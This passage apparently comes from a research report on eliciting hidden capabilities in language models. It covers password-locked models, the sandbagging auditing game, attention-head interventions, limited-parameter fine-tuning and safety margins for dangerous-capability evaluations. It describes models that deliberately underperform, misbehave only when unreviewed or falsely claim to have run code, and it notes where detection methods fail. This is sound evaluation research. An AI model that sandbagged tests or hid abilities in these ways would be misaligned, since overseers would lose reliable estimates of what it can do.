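But "up to half" describes only the best results, and training thousands of parameters to close part of the gap could either reveal an existing ability or teach a new one. Even a small change to the weights could in principle teach a new skill if the skill is simple enough. For example, the parity rule that Gemma 2 couldn't learn from 300 examples in a prompt fits in one sentence.

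Another approach is to give different models the same training. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes on 29 pieces of reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model improved substantially. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, although they got better at predicting held-out text of the same kind. They apparently learned to imitate the writing without reasoning any better. This suggests that the 29 examples revealed an ability the large model already had, though small models may be worse at learning from so few examples.

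### Excess description length

The number of trained parameters limits how much information training could have added to a model, but doesn't show how much it added. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the amount added.

It uses the same coding as the programs that store training examples. The model encodes each answer with its own probabilities and then trains on it, so later answers cost fewer bits as the model improves. Excess description length is the total cost of the answers minus what the same number of new answers would cost with the final model:

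EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on answer i just before the model trains on it, and L is the average loss on answers to held-out test questions after training. The sum covers only the first pass through the data, but training can continue for any number of passes. Ordinary training logs and a test set are enough to compute the formula.

For example, suppose the model gives four answers probabilities of 50%, 71%, 87% and 93%. Encoding them takes 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits, or 1.8 bits in total. If encoding each new answer with the final model takes 0.1 bits, four new answers would take 0.4 bits, so the excess description length is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 bits. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that remains after training and leaves what the model learned that carries over to new questions.

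Suppose another model starts and ends at the same code lengths but takes forty answers to get there, with the length falling evenly from 1.0 to 0.1 bits per answer. Encoding those answers takes 22 bits and encoding forty new ones would take 4, so the excess is 18 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the slower one absorbed about 13 times as much information.

If the answers are coin flips, each one takes 1 bit to encode before, during and after training, so the excess description length is zero. A LoRA could memorize thousands of flips and the excess would still be zero, because memorized flips don't help predict new ones. Excess description length therefore differs from program length and from the storage capacity that Tan and colleagues measured with random text.

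A single yes-or-no answer can carry more than one bit if it is surprising. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them gives Yes for a certain question. A Yes then carries 3 bits and identifies the right rule. Donoway and colleagues use such cases to explain how one example can unlock an ability. If the model already has the right skill among its candidates, the example only has to identify which one the task calls for. They go too far when they suggest that an answer can carry more information about the rule, on average, than the uncertainty in the answer allows. A No carries only 0.19 bits here, so the average is about 0.54 bits.

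### How the measure separates revealing from teaching

A single value of excess description length can't show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it, so Donoway and colleagues look at how the excess per example changes as the training set grows. If the ability was latent, the excess per example should fall from the start, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. It can rise before it falls if the model lacked the ability.

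Their simplest model of teaching explains the rise. A task consists of K separate facts, each training example reveals one of them at random, and knowing a fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. After n examples, the expected excess per example is about

Δ·(K/n)·[1 − (1 + n/K)·e^(−n/K)]

The table shows this calculation for a model that lacks 100 facts worth 4 bits each and, for comparison, a model that lacks only 4 bits of information, such as which of its existing skills to use.

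| Training examples | Excess per example, one missing piece | Excess per example, 100 missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.06 |
| 179 | 0.02 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

After ten examples, the model with 100 missing facts has been trained on about a tenth of them, so what it has learned rarely helps with a new question. The excess per example peaks at about 1.8 examples per fact and then falls, because further examples mostly repeat facts the model has already learned. The series of training sets has to start small, because an experimenter who started at 500 examples would see both curves falling and could easily mistake teaching the model new facts for revealing a hidden ability.

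Learning the answer format can make it harder to tell a hidden ability from an absent one. If a task requires "The answer is 12" and the model would have written only "12", it learns the wording from the first examples. This can make the excess per example fall early, even when a long period of teaching follows. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

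Another check is to shuffle the answers among the training questions, which destroys the rule that connects questions to answers but keeps the format and the set of possible answers. Any excess that remains must come from the format and the answer set, so it gives a rough estimate of how much of the original excess was unrelated to the ability.

### What the experiments found

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, in several model families. When a model already had the ability, it often needed only a few bits in a single example to reach a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching a missing ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

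The theory paper by Donoway and colleagues previews what appear to be the same experiments. In the most convincing one, the team first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, and then measured the excess on a task that needs it. The prior training changed the curve from the shape expected for teaching an ability to the shape expected for revealing one, and cut the amount of information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. Shuffling the labels brought the excess close to zero. Because the experimenters controlled whether the model had the skill, this result is much stronger evidence than a difference between two tasks when people only believe that the model can already do one and not the other.

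Donoway and colleagues also found that the amount of information per trained parameter predicts when a small adapter will do worse than full fine-tuning. Adapters fell behind at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for latent abilities, and at more than 1 bit for missing ones. The limit for missing abilities is close to the capacity that Tan and colleagues measured, so it could reflect storage space. The limit for latent abilities is far lower, and Donoway and colleagues leave the reason open.

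The measure depends on the training recipe, so comparisons need to use the same recipe throughout. If the learning rate is too low, the loss on the answers stays high for longer, and a latent ability can look like a missing one. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning. Real tasks may also mix known and unknown parts. A model might know a programming language well but not a particular way of attacking software written in it, and a single total for the task would combine the two.

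### Models that researchers have locked on purpose

Evaluators can test an elicitation method on a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models for this in 2024, training them to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Evaluators measure what the model can do with the password, then how much of that score a method can recover without it.

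Researchers trained models of about seven billion parameters to hide their ability to write code, solve competition mathematics problems, answer MMLU exam questions and explain mistakes in code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorize. Training on one area of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the others.

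Poor demonstrations were less effective. Locked models trained on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own score with the password, however many solutions they trained on. Reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to recognize correct answers, recovered most of the performance in coding. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak answers were rarely correct and so few could be rewarded.

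These locks may be easier to undo than natural ones, because the team added them by fine-tuning. In a toy task with very small networks, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, though they still needed only a small number of examples.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on locked models. They also built circuit-broken models, which resist elicitation better than ordinary password-locked ones. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed in both. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it in the circuit-broken models. Combining methods seemed to help, and the team recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

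It makes sense that steering failed on multiple-choice questions, because the correct letter changes from question to question while the steering vector stays the same. The vector can help only if it switches off whatever is suppressing the ability, and that suppression may not lie along a single direction.

### The auditing game

The testers of a locked model know that it has a hidden ability, which makes their task easier than an evaluator's. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, that removed this advantage. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar did so on many tasks, and Oak only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden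 piece of text. The other three did not underperform, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead a second team, which had to work out which models were underperforming and on what.

In the first phase, the testers had 160 hours of working time but couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They said Cedar was the only model that should be deployed, and they were more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was underperforming. One of those three was a public eight-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing.

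Prompting caused most of these mistakes. The testers tried many system prompts, some as irrelevant as Bible verses, and looked for unexpected jumps in the scores. Honest models often improved as much as the underperforming ones, and different models responded to different prompts. A large gain from a new prompt therefore shows that the first prompt was poor, but not that the model was hiding an ability.

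In the second phase, the testers had 80 more hours and could train the models. For each task, they took a single correct solution from a stronger model, trained on it for many passes, and kept the version with the largest gain. Cedar then scored higher than it had with the password, and the testers identified it correctly. In total, they identified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time before training any model on the capture-the-flag exercises. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

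Oak's password, however, raised the score by only 13 points, so about 22 points of the gain from training came from something else. The demonstration may have taught Oak how to approach these exercises, or it may have brought out ability that the model didn't show even with the password. Either way, using the gain from fine-tuning to estimate how much Oak was deliberately holding back would have given nearly three times the true figure.

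Honest models also improved. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and a reference model that the testers knew to be honest gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Choosing the best of many training checkpoints by their scores on the same test probably inflated such gains somewhat. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and the demonstration contained a complete winning game. Training gave them the answer, so the gain isn't evidence of what they knew before.

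Training a model on a different task from the one being tested avoids teaching it the answers. Training on a single science solution raised Cedar's score by 17 points on capture-the-flag and by 41 on tic-tac-toe. But training on a coding solution also raised the honest reference model's score on reasoning tasks by 10 points, and Oak's capture-the-flag score didn't improve after training on other tasks. So the presence or absence of gains on other tasks doesn't prove whether a model was underperforming.

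Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't help with either underperforming model. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. Anyone who only wants a good estimate of a model's ability can train every model and accept that the honest ones improve too. The estimate may still be too high if the training teaches the model something new. Cedar and Oak may also have been easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals.

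### Whether activation methods have caught up

Methods that use a model's internal activity did somewhat better than prompts in the auditing game, but not well enough to rely on. Probes, simple classifiers that read activations, correctly indicated deception in Cedar. They also responded to the double negatives in an honest model, and the testers didn't trust the probes enough to act on their results. The probes failed on Oak.

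*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) makes a stronger case for changing the activations directly. The researchers worked with attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each layer. They ran a model on 400 MMLU questions, once with a prompt asking for correct answers and once with a prompt giving it a reason to answer wrongly. For each prompt, they measured how closely every pair of heads varied together across questions and linked the top 25% of pairs. They then found the heads that lost the most links within their own group when the model was underperforming, and set those heads' outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt.

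Across four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, switching off the chosen heads recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random heads, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. It also added to the gain from prompting. Llama-3.3-70B scored 16.5% on MMLU when told to underperform, 20.0% with five worked examples in the prompt, and 47.1% with the examples and the chosen heads switched off. LoRA training reached 74.5%.

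In these tests, however, a prompt causes the underperformance, and finding the right heads requires another prompt that produces honest answers. An evaluator who had that second prompt could use it directly, without finding the heads.

The team also tested Mistral models with the two kinds of lock from Hofstätter and colleagues, this time without using the password. The table shows percent accuracy with the better of two prompting methods for each model. The last column gives results for a trained version of the intervention.

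| Locked model | Best prompt | Same prompt, heads off | LoRA | Full fine-tune | Trained heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8 | 58.4 | 39.2 | 28.2 | 52.3 |
| Password-locked, instruct | 51.4 | 52.7 | 21.5 | 17.8 | 51.6 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 60.8 | 60.8 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 28.1 | 28.1 | 34.0 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

Switching off heads raised the score by at most 1.4 points with any prompt here. The trained version did better on the hardest model. It replaces each chosen head's output z with g·z + u(v·z) and fits g, u and v to correct demonstrations. This is in effect a small weight update, like the input-dependent steering of Adila and colleagues, so its gains count as gains from fine-tuning.

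Activation methods that need no training therefore haven't caught up on models trained to hide an ability. Niyigaba and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show whether their method would work on the coding task, where only fine-tuning worked on the tougher models. They didn't compare their method with steering vectors, but steering had already failed on multiple-choice questions in the earlier study.

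Ordinary fine-tuning also did surprisingly badly, scoring well below a good prompt on both password-locked models. A likely reason is too little data. The study includes runs with as few as four demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to recover most of the performance on MMLU. Even so, a fine-tune can reveal less than a prompt, so it makes sense to run both and keep the higher score.

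### Limiting the training on purpose

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviors, which a model can produce but shows only in unusual circumstances. Training on enough data can teach almost any behavior, whether or not the model had a tendency toward it, so they train only a random fraction of the parameters and check which behaviors appear early. They then divide each behavior's score after this limited training by its score after training all the parameters.

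In one test, Kane and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on examples of three behaviors: falsely claiming to have run code, lashing out in anger, and recommending hard drugs. In an earlier automated search, other researchers had found prompts that made the model do the first but none that made it do the other two. With 5% of the parameters trained, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

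This fits the idea of a hidden tendency, but safety training could also explain it. That training may make the model slower to learn anger and drug advice than false claims about code, even if the model has no hidden tendency toward any of the three.

Their experiments with paired models avoid this problem, because both models in a pair learn the same behavior. The team built five pairs from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out an obvious danger, only when the system prompt said that nobody would review its answers. The other always behaved well. The team couldn't tell the models in a pair apart with ten kinds of prompt attack, but could in all five pairs by training 5% of the parameters on 450 open examples of the behavior. For four of the behaviors, the difference between the models was usually largest when the team trained 3% to 10% of the parameters.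 For the fifth, leaving tasks unfinished, it took 10% to 50%.

The two models' dose-response curves differ only at intermediate amounts of training. Very light training reveals nothing, and heavy training teaches both models the behavior, so an evaluator has to test a control to find the range in between. The method requires examples of the suspected behavior, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it raises false alarms or misses a hidden ability.

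### Fine-tuning as the default

Fine-tuning has recovered abilities that prompts and steering missed, sometimes from a single demonstration. By 2024 several large developers planned to use it in their evaluations. But it takes more work than prompting. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that developers can reuse a single "helpful-only" model to evaluate many abilities with prompts, whereas fine-tuning requires training the model on each task.

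The main objection to using fine-tuning to find hidden abilities is that it can teach the ability it is supposed to reveal. This matters little when estimating what someone could get the model to do with a little training, since an ability that takes ten examples to teach is nearly as important as a hidden one. But confusing a taught ability with a hidden one leads to a wrong answer about whether a developer has removed the ability, whether users could reach it with prompts, or whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

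Several controls can help:

| Control | Result that suggests a hidden ability |
|---|---|
| Give the same training to a similar model that lacks the ability | Only the tested model improves much |
| Train on 1, 4, 16 and 64 examples, or on very few parameters | Most of the gain comes at the smallest dose |
| Shuffle the answers or use wrong ones | Some of the gain remains, though the examples can't have taught the task |
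| Use solutions from a weaker model | The tested model does clearly better than the one that wrote them |
| Test on questions whose answers the examples can't supply | The gain carries over, as when sixteen capitals unlocked others |
| Teach the ability to a copy of the model first | The tested model's curve resembles the copy's |

The comparison with a similar model is probably the most useful, because it shows how much the same training can teach. But a suitable model is hard to find, since a smaller one may improve less only because it learns less well, and one of the same size may have the ability hidden too. In the auditing game, honest models gained 10 points from one demonstration, so a gain of that size in a suspect model would be weak evidence of a hidden ability. A much larger gain from the same training would be stronger evidence, provided that the demonstration didn't contain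 the answers.

Some of these tests are informative only when they succeed. For example, training a model on wrong answers can unlock a hidden ability, but it can also damage performance, so a score that doesn't improve is little evidence that the ability is absent.

A low score after fine-tuning also needs a control. An evaluator can lock a copy of the model on the same task and check whether the same fine-tune recovers the ability. If it doesn't, the original's low score is poor evidence that the ability is missing. If it does, the low score is better evidence but still incomplete, because a natural failure may be harder to undo than a deliberate lock.

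A hidden ability is hardest to tell from an absent one when nobody can write good demonstrations, for example because the model may be better at the task than the people testing it. In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, weaker demonstrations left much of the ability hidden. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations from another model could disrupt a reasoning model's own way of working. Reinforcement learning avoids demonstrations, but it needs a reliable way to judge answers and a model that succeeds at least occasionally. If no attempt succeeds, testers still can't tell whether the ability is hidden or absent.

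## Using the comparison in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation estimates how well a model could do something harmful, such as break into a company's network, so that a developer or government can decide whether to restrict the model. They need an upper estimate, but a score from one prompt only shows how well the model did for one tester, and it may do better for someone else.

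Getting from a measurement to a decision takes six steps:

1. State whose effort the test represents.
2. Choose the interventions which that person could use.
3. Raise the effort on each intervention, and on combinations, until the score stops rising.
4. Estimate how much ability the test still missed.
5. Set a margin for that amount and for methods that people may discover later.
6. Report what nobody tried.

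Suppose a developer will restrict a model if it could solve 60% of a set of hacking exercises. With the best of a hundred prompts, it solves 40%. After fine-tuning on twenty worked solutions, it solves 52% with the same prompt. Whether 52% is low enough depends on all the other steps.

### Whose effort the test represents

Redwood Research separates two questions that evaluators often try to answer with the same experiments. The first is how much capability a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, building software around it or fine-tuning it. The second is how dangerous the model could become if an input in ordinary use unintentionally triggers behavior that the test did not.

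When the adversaries are human, a team of testers stands in for them, and the estimate holds if the team is at least as capable as the attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the likely attackers combined and have more skill. The comparison is harder when attackers' methods keep improving, since no team can stand in for everyone who will ever work on a model. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve, but once the weights are released, a bad result comes too late to withdraw them.

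The question about ordinary use has little to do with anyone's skill. To answer it, the developer needs a stand-in that does at least as well on the dangerous task as the real model might after deployment. If the real model might be holding back during tests, the stand-in has to be a version that doesn't.

The same score can therefore be right for only one of the two questions. A customer with only a chat window can't fine-tune the model, so they couldn't reach the 52% in the example that way. But 52% may still be the right figure for ordinary use, because some prompt in deployment might unlock the same capability.

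| Who | What they can usually do |
|---|---|
| Someone with a chat account | Prompts, worked examples, repeated attempts |
| A developer who pays for API access | All of that, plus tools, software that runs the model in a loop, and fine-tuning where the provider sells it |
| Someone who has the weights | All of that, plus steering and any fine-tune they can afford |
| Nobody in particular | Whatever ordinary inputs happen to unlock |

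The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that attackers with the same access can differ in technical skill at eliciting abilities, knowledge of the field and computing resources. An attacker needs knowledge of the field to write good prompts and recognize a good answer. An evaluator who employs experts may therefore overestimate what a novice could do with the same model, but underestimating what an attacker could do is more dangerous.

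### Raising the effort

The institute wrote its protocol as a checklist so that its teams would run comparable experiments. The steps include setting a proper baseline, choosing a type of analysis, running a pilot study and keeping test material out of the training data. The checklist also includes finding and fixing gross failures, checking that the model is using its tools properly and trying every prompting technique that might help. Researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones, which saves colleagues from repeating the failures.

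The institute's examples of elicitation include prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticize one another. They don't include steering or fine-tuning. The list is reasonable for an attacker who has only API access, but a test that represents an attacker who has the model's weights also needs steering and fine-tuning.

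Looking for gross failures can matter more than any clever prompt. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the test software, or harness, deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old moves, used compaction, which summarizes the older part of a long conversation. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as many tokens.

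The model had more of its own earlier text to read, but OpenAI did not change its weights or add a steering vector. In this report's terms, this is a change to the prompt, although few people would think of the software that made it as part of the prompt.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested a stronger model on the benchmark's semi-private games. It tested the model with its standard harness, in which the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep, and with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, so it isn't the share of games solved.

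| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, each increase in reasoning effort helped less than the one before, adding 16.2 points, then 4.5, then 3.4. An evaluator who raised the effort until the curve flattened might have put the ceiling below 70%, but with the adapter the model already scored 98.4% on medium effort. A flat curve shows only the ceiling of one intervention in one setup, so the third step includes combinations, and the harness needs as much attention as the wording of the prompt. The setup with the adapter was also cheaper, at $17,332 against $26,098 for the standard harness at maximum effort, so a larger budget for the standard harness would not have made up the difference.

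GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version, scored 70.3% with the standard harness in November 2026 and 100% with the adapter, a gap of 29.7 points. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports this result. The gap between the best scores was 37.2 points for GPT-6 Astra and 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, so the gap for one model is a poor guide to the gap for the next. Adding Sol's 25 points to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% would have predicted about 88%, but the model reached 99.9%.

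ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test a dangerous ability, and its plain harness is meant to compare models from different companies on equal terms. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, now accepts settings that a company offers to all its API users and did not develop for the test. According to The Decoder, he requires testers to report the settings and the cost clearly. Either harness is defensible for ranking models, but only the higher score counts for an upper estimate, since anyone with API access could have used the same settings.

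### Compute-equivalent gain

Evaluators need some way to express how much an intervention adds that makes sense across prompts, tools and fine-tunes. Davidson and colleagues proposed one in 2023, called compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the compute used for the original training to improve a score as much as the intervention does:

G = C* / C₀

Here C₀ is the compute used to train the model, and C* is the compute a model of the same family would need to reach the improved score without the intervention. Researchers estimate C* from a curve fitted to the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute.

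The curve is usually S-shaped. If the log-odds of a correct answer rise by b for every tenfold increase in compute, the gain follows directly from the log-odds shift:

G = 10^(shift / b)

Suppose a better prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 60% on each of two benchmarks, a shift of 0.81 in log-odds. Let b be the log-odds gain from ten times the compute. On the first benchmark, b is 1, so ten times the compute would raise a 40% score to 64%, and the prompt matches a 6.5-fold increase in compute. On the second, b is 2, so ten times the compute would raise the score to 83%, and the prompt matches only a 2.5-fold increase. The prompt's compute equivalent is smaller on the second benchmark because compute helps more there.

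The factor can be misleadingly large for abilities that hardly improve with compute. With b at 0.2, the same prompt would be equivalent to multiplying compute by about 11,000, but this means only that more training is a bad way to get that ability. The factor is also sensitive to small errors in scores near the top of the scale. With b at 1, an error of one percentage point changes the factor by about 70% at a score of 95%, compared with about 10% at a score of 50%.

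Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* summarizes a survey by Davidson and colleagues of published ways to enhance a trained model. The survey covered tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that structure the model's reasoning), methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. On benchmarks they suited, most enhancements improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Preparing a model to use one always took less than 10% of the original training compute, and often less than 0.1%. Most didn't increase the compute needed to run the model, though a few increased the compute per answer by up to about a hundredfold. The survey had no category for activation steering.

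The factor measures an enhancement's effect but not the resources it needs, and behavioral leverage depends on both. Two enhancements that each have a factor of 10 count as equal on that benchmark, even if one is a sentence in the prompt and the other needs a hundred attempts per question.

Epoch AI later applied the same idea to reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. This is a much larger intervention than a small fine-tune, though it probably added less than 20% to the compute used in the original training. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, the gain over GPT-4o was a factor of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Estimates for other pairs of models and two mathematics tests ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, training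 and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10 would be the product of two factors of roughly 3.2.

Those estimates rest on little data. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from, and the factor depends on how long the model is allowed to think. Both sets of estimates also describe old models. Their most lasting lesson is that the factor varies widely across tasks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, which corresponds to a factor of 1. The tasks that gained most tended to have answers that a program can check, which is not true of every dangerous task.

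The gain from an enhancement also depends on the size of the model. Fine-tuning on 29 pieces of reasoning, described in the last section, helped a 32-billion-parameter model substantially but did little for smaller ones. An evaluator who measured the gain on a small model to save money would have estimated a factor of about 1 and set no margin for the large model. Factors from separate enhancements also don't necessarily multiply. If two methods each give a factor of 5, they may correct the same fault, in which case their combined factor is 5, not 25.

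### From a gap to a margin

The elicitation gap consists of abilities that testers missed but could have found with existing methods, and abilities that people will bring out with methods discovered while the model is in use. For the second kind, Epoch AI recommends a "safety buffer", in which a developer restricts a model if later enhancements would probably make its abilities dangerous.

A password-locked copy of the model gives an estimate of the first part. In the invented example, suppose the copy solves 50% of the exercises with its password and the testers get 45% without it. They missed 0.20 in log-odds. If gains add in log-odds, an adjusted estimate is

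adjusted log-odds = measured log-odds + missed + b·log₁₀(G)

where G is now the compute-equivalent gain expected from later methods. The table uses the measured 52%, with b set to 1. The last column gives the highest score a model could get in the test and still have an adjusted score below the developer's limit of 60%.

| Allowance for later methods | Adjusted score | Highest acceptable test score |
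|---|---|---|
| None (G = 1) | 57% | 55% |
| G = 5 | 73% | 38% |
| G = 30 | 85% | 22% |

The model passes only if the developer expects almost no progress from later methods, because a further improvement by a factor of just 1.3 would bring its score to 60%. Sampling error could also change the verdict. With 100 exercises, the 95% interval around 52% runs from about 42% to 62%, which includes the limit.

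The 0.20 in this calculation is likely too small, because artificial locks are probably easier to undo than natural failures. The evidence that effects add in log-odds comes mostly from examples and steering vectors on Yes-or-No questions, and hacking exercises may behave differently. A margin can also be too cautious. At a factor of 30, the developer would have to restrict any model that solved more than 22% of the exercises, including many that nobody could bring to 60%. Still, an explicit calculation lets a critic dispute one number at a time, which is harder when an evaluator only calls the margin "adequate".

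A developer who can repeat the test every few months needs a smaller allowance for methods developed later, because the allowance only has to cover those that appear before the next test.

### Prompting a model that doesn't refuse

Many models refuse dangerous requests, so developers often test a helpful-only version, trained to follow instructions without refusing. Redwood Research sets out an argument for treating the results of prompting this version as an upper estimate of the model's dangerous capabilities.

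The developer first lists reasons the model might perform below its ability. It might hold back deliberately, keep some reluctance to do harm, or imitate what a typical person would write instead of working out the best answer. Helpful-only training should remove any habit that also shows up during that training. A general reluctance to do harm, for instance, will show up whenever the training includes a few dangerous tasks. The model could still underperform on just the few tasks that matter most, and the developer has to argue separately that this is unlikely.

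The auditing game partly tests the step about habits. Training on other tasks helped Cedar, which underperformed on many kinds of task, but not Oak, which underperformed only on hacking exercises. This fits the argument that narrow underperformance can survive broad training, though two models are a small sample.

The argument then depends entirely on showing that narrow underperformance is unlikely, which is harder to do for current models. Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence: the model can't work out how to hold back, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does better on easy questions than on hard ones in the usual way. When it wrote the essay, it judged that models weren't capable of targeted underperformance. Current models often recognize a test, so a developer can no longer assume that. Trends can also mislead, because a poor harness that lowers every model's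 score can still produce a smooth curve.

### Fine-tuning on the dangerous task

Fine-tuning on the dangerous tasks themselves directly targets a model's habit of holding back only on particular kinds of task. The testers split their dangerous tasks into a training set and a test set, train the model on the first and measure its performance on the second. The result is an upper estimate of the model's capability only if three conditions hold. A model that would hold back on the test tasks must also hold back on the training tasks, holding back there must lower its reward or raise its loss, and the training must remove the habit.

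There is good reason to expect the last part to work, because "don't hold back" is a simple change that should take few examples to teach, and results from locked models mostly support this. The other parts are less certain. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks split into two groups of five. If collusion with other models is in the test group, and the model holds back only on collusion, training on the other group never addresses the problem. More varied tasks would help, but there are few dangerous tasks to choose from, and testers often keep the two groups different on purpose so that training doesn't teach the model the answers.

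Training on human demonstrations can also fail, because a model can often tell its own text from someone else's. It could imitate the demonstrations in training and still hold back when it writes its own answer. Testers could make this harder by switching between the model's text and human text at irregular points. People may also demonstrate a strategy that doesn't suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to work like a person could lower its score.

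Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own strategy, but a model that avoids trying its best strategy never gets rewarded for it. Redwood Research thinks people could often deal with this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. Training can also fail to bring out a skill when the model has no bad intent. For example, a model's ability to learn over weeks of work, by building up notes or an internal memory, may have emerged from training on shorter tasks, and a tester may have no practical way to train it directly.

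Neither argument gives a guarantee, but each covers some of the other's gaps. Redwood Research accepts that some underperformance may remain, as long as the safety margin is large enough to cover it. It makes sense to first prompt a helpful-only model on every task, then fine-tune it on the tasks where a higher score would change the decision, and then prompt the fine-tuned model as well.

### When safety rests on limited ability

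A developer can argue that a model is safe because it couldn't do much harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it has no tendency to cause harm. Underestimating the model's ability weakens the first argument most.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is the first claim in the case about misaligned models in its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, which also lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models'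 capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. Their review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

If the risk is low mainly because the model lacks a dangerous capability, any capability that the evaluation fails to elicit reduces safety by the same amount. When strong safeguards are also in place, a capability estimate could be ten points too low without much consequence. Without them, the same error could mean that a model judged unable to carry out a long covert plan can sometimes do so.

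Tests can also fail to give an upper estimate because they are too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's ability, although the model sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR judged from all its evidence that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that setting a limit from testing alone would require more hard tasks. When a model already solves nearly every task, a stronger prompt or fine-tune has no room to raise the score, so a flat curve doesn't show that the model has reached its limit.

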